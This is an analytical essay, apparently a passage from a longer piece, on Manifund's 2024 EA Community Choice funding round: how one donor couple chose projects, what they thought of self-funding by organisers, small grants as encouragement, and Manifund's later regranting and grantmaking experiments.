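Arepo cared most about track record, by which he meant a few months of real work on the project or a similar one, not an impressive CV or an elite university. The organiser of a newer project could partly make up for a short record by convincing him that they would keep going if the work took longer than expected.

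His next priority was concrete plans, which he valued well above grand goals. He backed the Yes on IP28 campaign because its proposal was just about specific enough, although he thought it was incredibly unlikely to succeed. He needed less detail from groups he already trusted, and supported very open-ended requests from Giving What We Can and EA for Christians. He also wanted organisers to say what failure would look like and when they would stop.

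He was skeptical of theories of change, the charts and narratives charities use to explain how their activities lead to results. He wrote that people can tell such a story about anything, so he found a short account with "a concrete datum or two" more persuasive. One reader who works on social enterprise in global health agreed that funders who weigh these theories heavily reward the best storytellers.

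This is mostly how a professional grantmaker works. Manifund had suggested that people reward projects that had already benefited them, but only some of the couple's choices did so. One of their top picks was past research on Covid by a writer named Elizabeth, whose other research had made the partner's life better. Arepo gave extra to CEEALAR, a housing project where he had worked closely and unpaid for several years. For much of the list, though, they were judging strangers' written proposals. A LessWrong user who replied to Austin's post came closer to Manifund's suggestion, giving to Lighthaven because it was very well run and seemed to need the money.

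### What they made of the projects

Arepo is sympathetic in theory to longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in decisions now. But he found the animal welfare proposals much more convincing than the longtermist ones, nearly all of which were about AI. The AI proposals seemed less well constructed, and their teams had weaker records. He said he might have judged them this way because he is comparatively sceptical that AI is a unique threat to humanity's survival. He also suggested that longtermist work may attract idealists without much practical ability, or that the better AI projects already had plenty of funding. If the last explanation is right, the round's proposals were a poor sample of AI safety work.

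The matches partly fit his preference, because animal advocacy received much more than AI if the four largest matches are excluded. His own picks did less well. The couple's notes on their gifts mention nothing resembling Lightcone or Act I, the two largest recipients. The Serbian office for AI safety researchers, which one of them voted a standout, received a match of $211. An interpretability project in Southeast Asia, almost certainly WhiteBox Research, received $575. The Chinese EA group did better, receiving most of the money that went to city and national groups. The couple both considered it incredibly important and thought that a single outdated post had held back EA in China.

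Arepo was surprised to see so little global health work in the round. Manifund's definition of a community project partly explains this, since a charity that hands out bednets doesn't obviously help anyone learn about EA or meet others in it. But 14 animal advocacy projects received matches under the same loose definition, so global health groups could probably have taken part if they had applied.

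He also found less community building than he expected, and he considered most of it poorly thought through. He believes community builders were unfairly blamed for FTX, and many of their projects were among the last he cut. He acknowledged that it is hard to build a track record in work that hardly anyone funds. His emphasis on track record therefore counted against the groups the round was meant to help.

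Arepo concluded from this that EA was "still incredibly funding constrained", with a lot of creativity going unsupported. The round is weak evidence for that, because people list projects on a fundraising site when they want money, and he expected many of these projects to have little value. He did see firsthand a shortage of small grants for people willing to try things.

### Giving to your own project

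Arepo, who like many participants had his own project in the round, took "a very dim view" of people who gave themselves a large part of their allotment. He thought the round was valuable mainly for the information in people's choices, and that organisers who gave to their own projects threw that information away and let the allotments go to whoever claimed them first. Most organisers that he had seen gave themselves nothing, though the few who did fund themselves used their whole allotment.

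His partner also found it off-putting but was more lenient towards groups whose members could say they had personally benefited from the group. The partner thought it was much worse for individuals to fund their own work, or for people to fund their own projects that weren't aimed at the EA community, because they couldn't say they had benefited in the same way.

Manifund allowed all of this as long as the donor disclosed it in a comment. Disclosure lets people reading the project's page discount the gift, but it doesn't change the match, because the formula treats an organiser's $100 like anyone else's. Habryka's $750 to Lightcone probably moved about $1,400 of matching money.

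The partner's exception would probably cover Habryka, since Lightcone is a group and serves many people in EA. It also fits the round's purpose better than Arepo's stricter view, because the people with the most local knowledge of a project are often involved in it. Arepo's gift to CEEALAR shows how hard it is to separate local knowledge from partiality. He had volunteered there for years, so his gift was better informed than most, but a stranger could reasonably have called it partial. Manifund could have kept the rule and still met much of Arepo's objection by not matching organisers' gifts to their own projects.

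### Small grants as encouragement

In the comments on Manifund's announcement, Jason made a different case for small grants. Many of the projects were run by volunteers, and he thought a few hundred dollars could help them get much more out of their work. He was surprised to find that encouragement mattered to him too. By giving money, other members of the community tell a volunteer that they have noticed the work and that "you belong". He thought this would mean most to people far from San Francisco and London, including organisers in poorer countries.

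He didn't want to fund everything, and warned against concluding that "everyone has won and all must win prizes". He said that encouragement could be the deciding reason only for the smallest grants, so he sometimes made sure that a project got at least something. He wasn't very worried about encouraging people to continue with the wrong project, because most of these volunteers had ordinary jobs and might otherwise do no similar work.

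Jason guessed that once a gift passes a fairly low threshold, making it larger adds little encouragement. If so, the round did more good than the small matches suggest, since $107 may have given the Latvian group most of the encouragement that $1,000 would have. Arepo and his partner had similarly decided that one more signal of support was worth more to a project than another $10. But about 25 of the listed projects never received a match, and an organiser who publicly asks the community for money and gets almost none may well feel discouraged.

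### Manifund's missing write-up

As far as the public record shows, Manifund has not published a retrospective. In its October 2024 newsletter, it promised a "writeup to come, someday…". In January 2026, its page for the round still had a sign-up for news of when the projects would go live.

Manifund did publish an account of an earlier programme. In 2024 it ran an impact market, in which investors back projects in return for a share of any money later awarded for their results. When the market drew less attention than hoped, Manifund gave a small group of enthusiasts, including Jason, $500 each to invest, with any profit going to charity. Its account of that programme included payment delays of four to five weeks on a few grants. In a similar account of EA Community Choice, Manifund could have reported how many people claimed allotments, how much of their own money they added and whether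 anyone cheated.

Manifund asks grant recipients for updates on their work, but it would be hard to credit the round with much of what the two largest recipients have done since. Lightcone's match was about a tenth of what it has raised on the site. Marc Andreessen's $32,000 donation to Act I was more than twice its match. If the donation arrived before donations locked, it may also account for about half of that match under the published formula. The round's effects should be easier to see at Connect For Animals and New Roots, where the match made up about two-thirds of what each had raised on Manifund.

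### What came after the round

Before the round, a commenter asked whether Manifund might repeat it or make it permanent. Austin answered that he would be much more excited to run and raise money for further rounds if many people and projects took part. He added that a success should also attract larger institutional donors. He thought such a round needed at least about $100,000 to be worth running, and doubted that small donations could add up to that. The round did well by his test of participation, with 340 participants and allotments that ran out within hours, but Manifund's next experiments were of a different kind.

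One was an AI system for judging proposals, which Nottingham (2025) described in *Announcing Manival*. It searches the web, scores a project on criteria the user chooses and passes the scores to a language model for an overall verdict. One suggested criterion was the strength of a project's theory of change, which Arepo had learned to ignore.

Manifund's main effort went into regranting. *Why self fund your regranting*, a 2026 Manifund post appealing to people with at least $50,000 to give, lists "quadratic funding + airdropped microgrants" among the things Manifund has tried, along with prediction markets and essay contests. It says that how best to divide money among public goods is still unsolved, and that Manifund will keep experimenting and publishing what it finds.

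The argument for regranting is similar to the one for the 2024 round. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* says that full-time grantmakers have limited knowledge, and that many other people have the contacts or specialised knowledge to spot a few good opportunities. But regranting gives far fewer people control of far more money. In 2025, 13 regrantors gave away $2 million, or about $154,000 each, nearly 200 times the largest allotment in the 2024 round.

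Regranting has also produced a success that Manifund can show donors. In 2023 its regrantors gave $143,000 to Timaeus, a new AI safety research group that later merged into an organisation with a $160 million grant. Manifund estimates that this early stake would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it has spent on all its regranting. The estimate is based on what a later funder was willing to pay rather than what the research achieved, but nobody has published even a rough equivalent for EA Community Choice.

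Other programmes around Manifund have kept parts of the idea. Manifund's *Find funding fast* describes "microgrants" from the AI researcher Leo Gao, but these are $10,000 each and Gao chooses the recipients. A $1 million AI safety round in 2026, described on Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* page, relies on three expert reviewers and requires public progress reports every quarter. Its organisers also set aside $100,000, the same amount as the 2024 allotments, for the best commenters to give away. Commenters qualify by showing good judgement in public, whereas participants in 2024 only had to fill in a form.

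In a comment on a proposal for an AI-run company, apparently from 2026, Austin wrote that he had recommended $100 for it "through Community Choice" and was adding $1,500 through something called Sunlight. He disclosed that the organiser was a former colleague and housemate. The $100 matches the basic allotment from 2024, so Manifund may be running or testing a new version of Community Choice, but it doesn't seem to have announced one or published any rules.

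The EA Forum has repeatedly held a cheaper kind of community vote. In its *Donation Election (2025)*, as in 2023 and 2024, users paid into a shared fund and decided by ranked-choice vote which organisations would receive it. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the forum, matched only the first $5,000. Voters needed an account created before the announcement, so a candidate's followers couldn't sign up just to vote for it, as Act I's supporters could on Manifund. An organiser could still vote for their own group, but couldn't put $750 behind it and draw more from a matching pool. The election was harder for informal projects to enter than Manifund's round, where someone with an idea and no organisation could post a page, because candidates had to be registered charities in the US or UK or have one as a sponsor.
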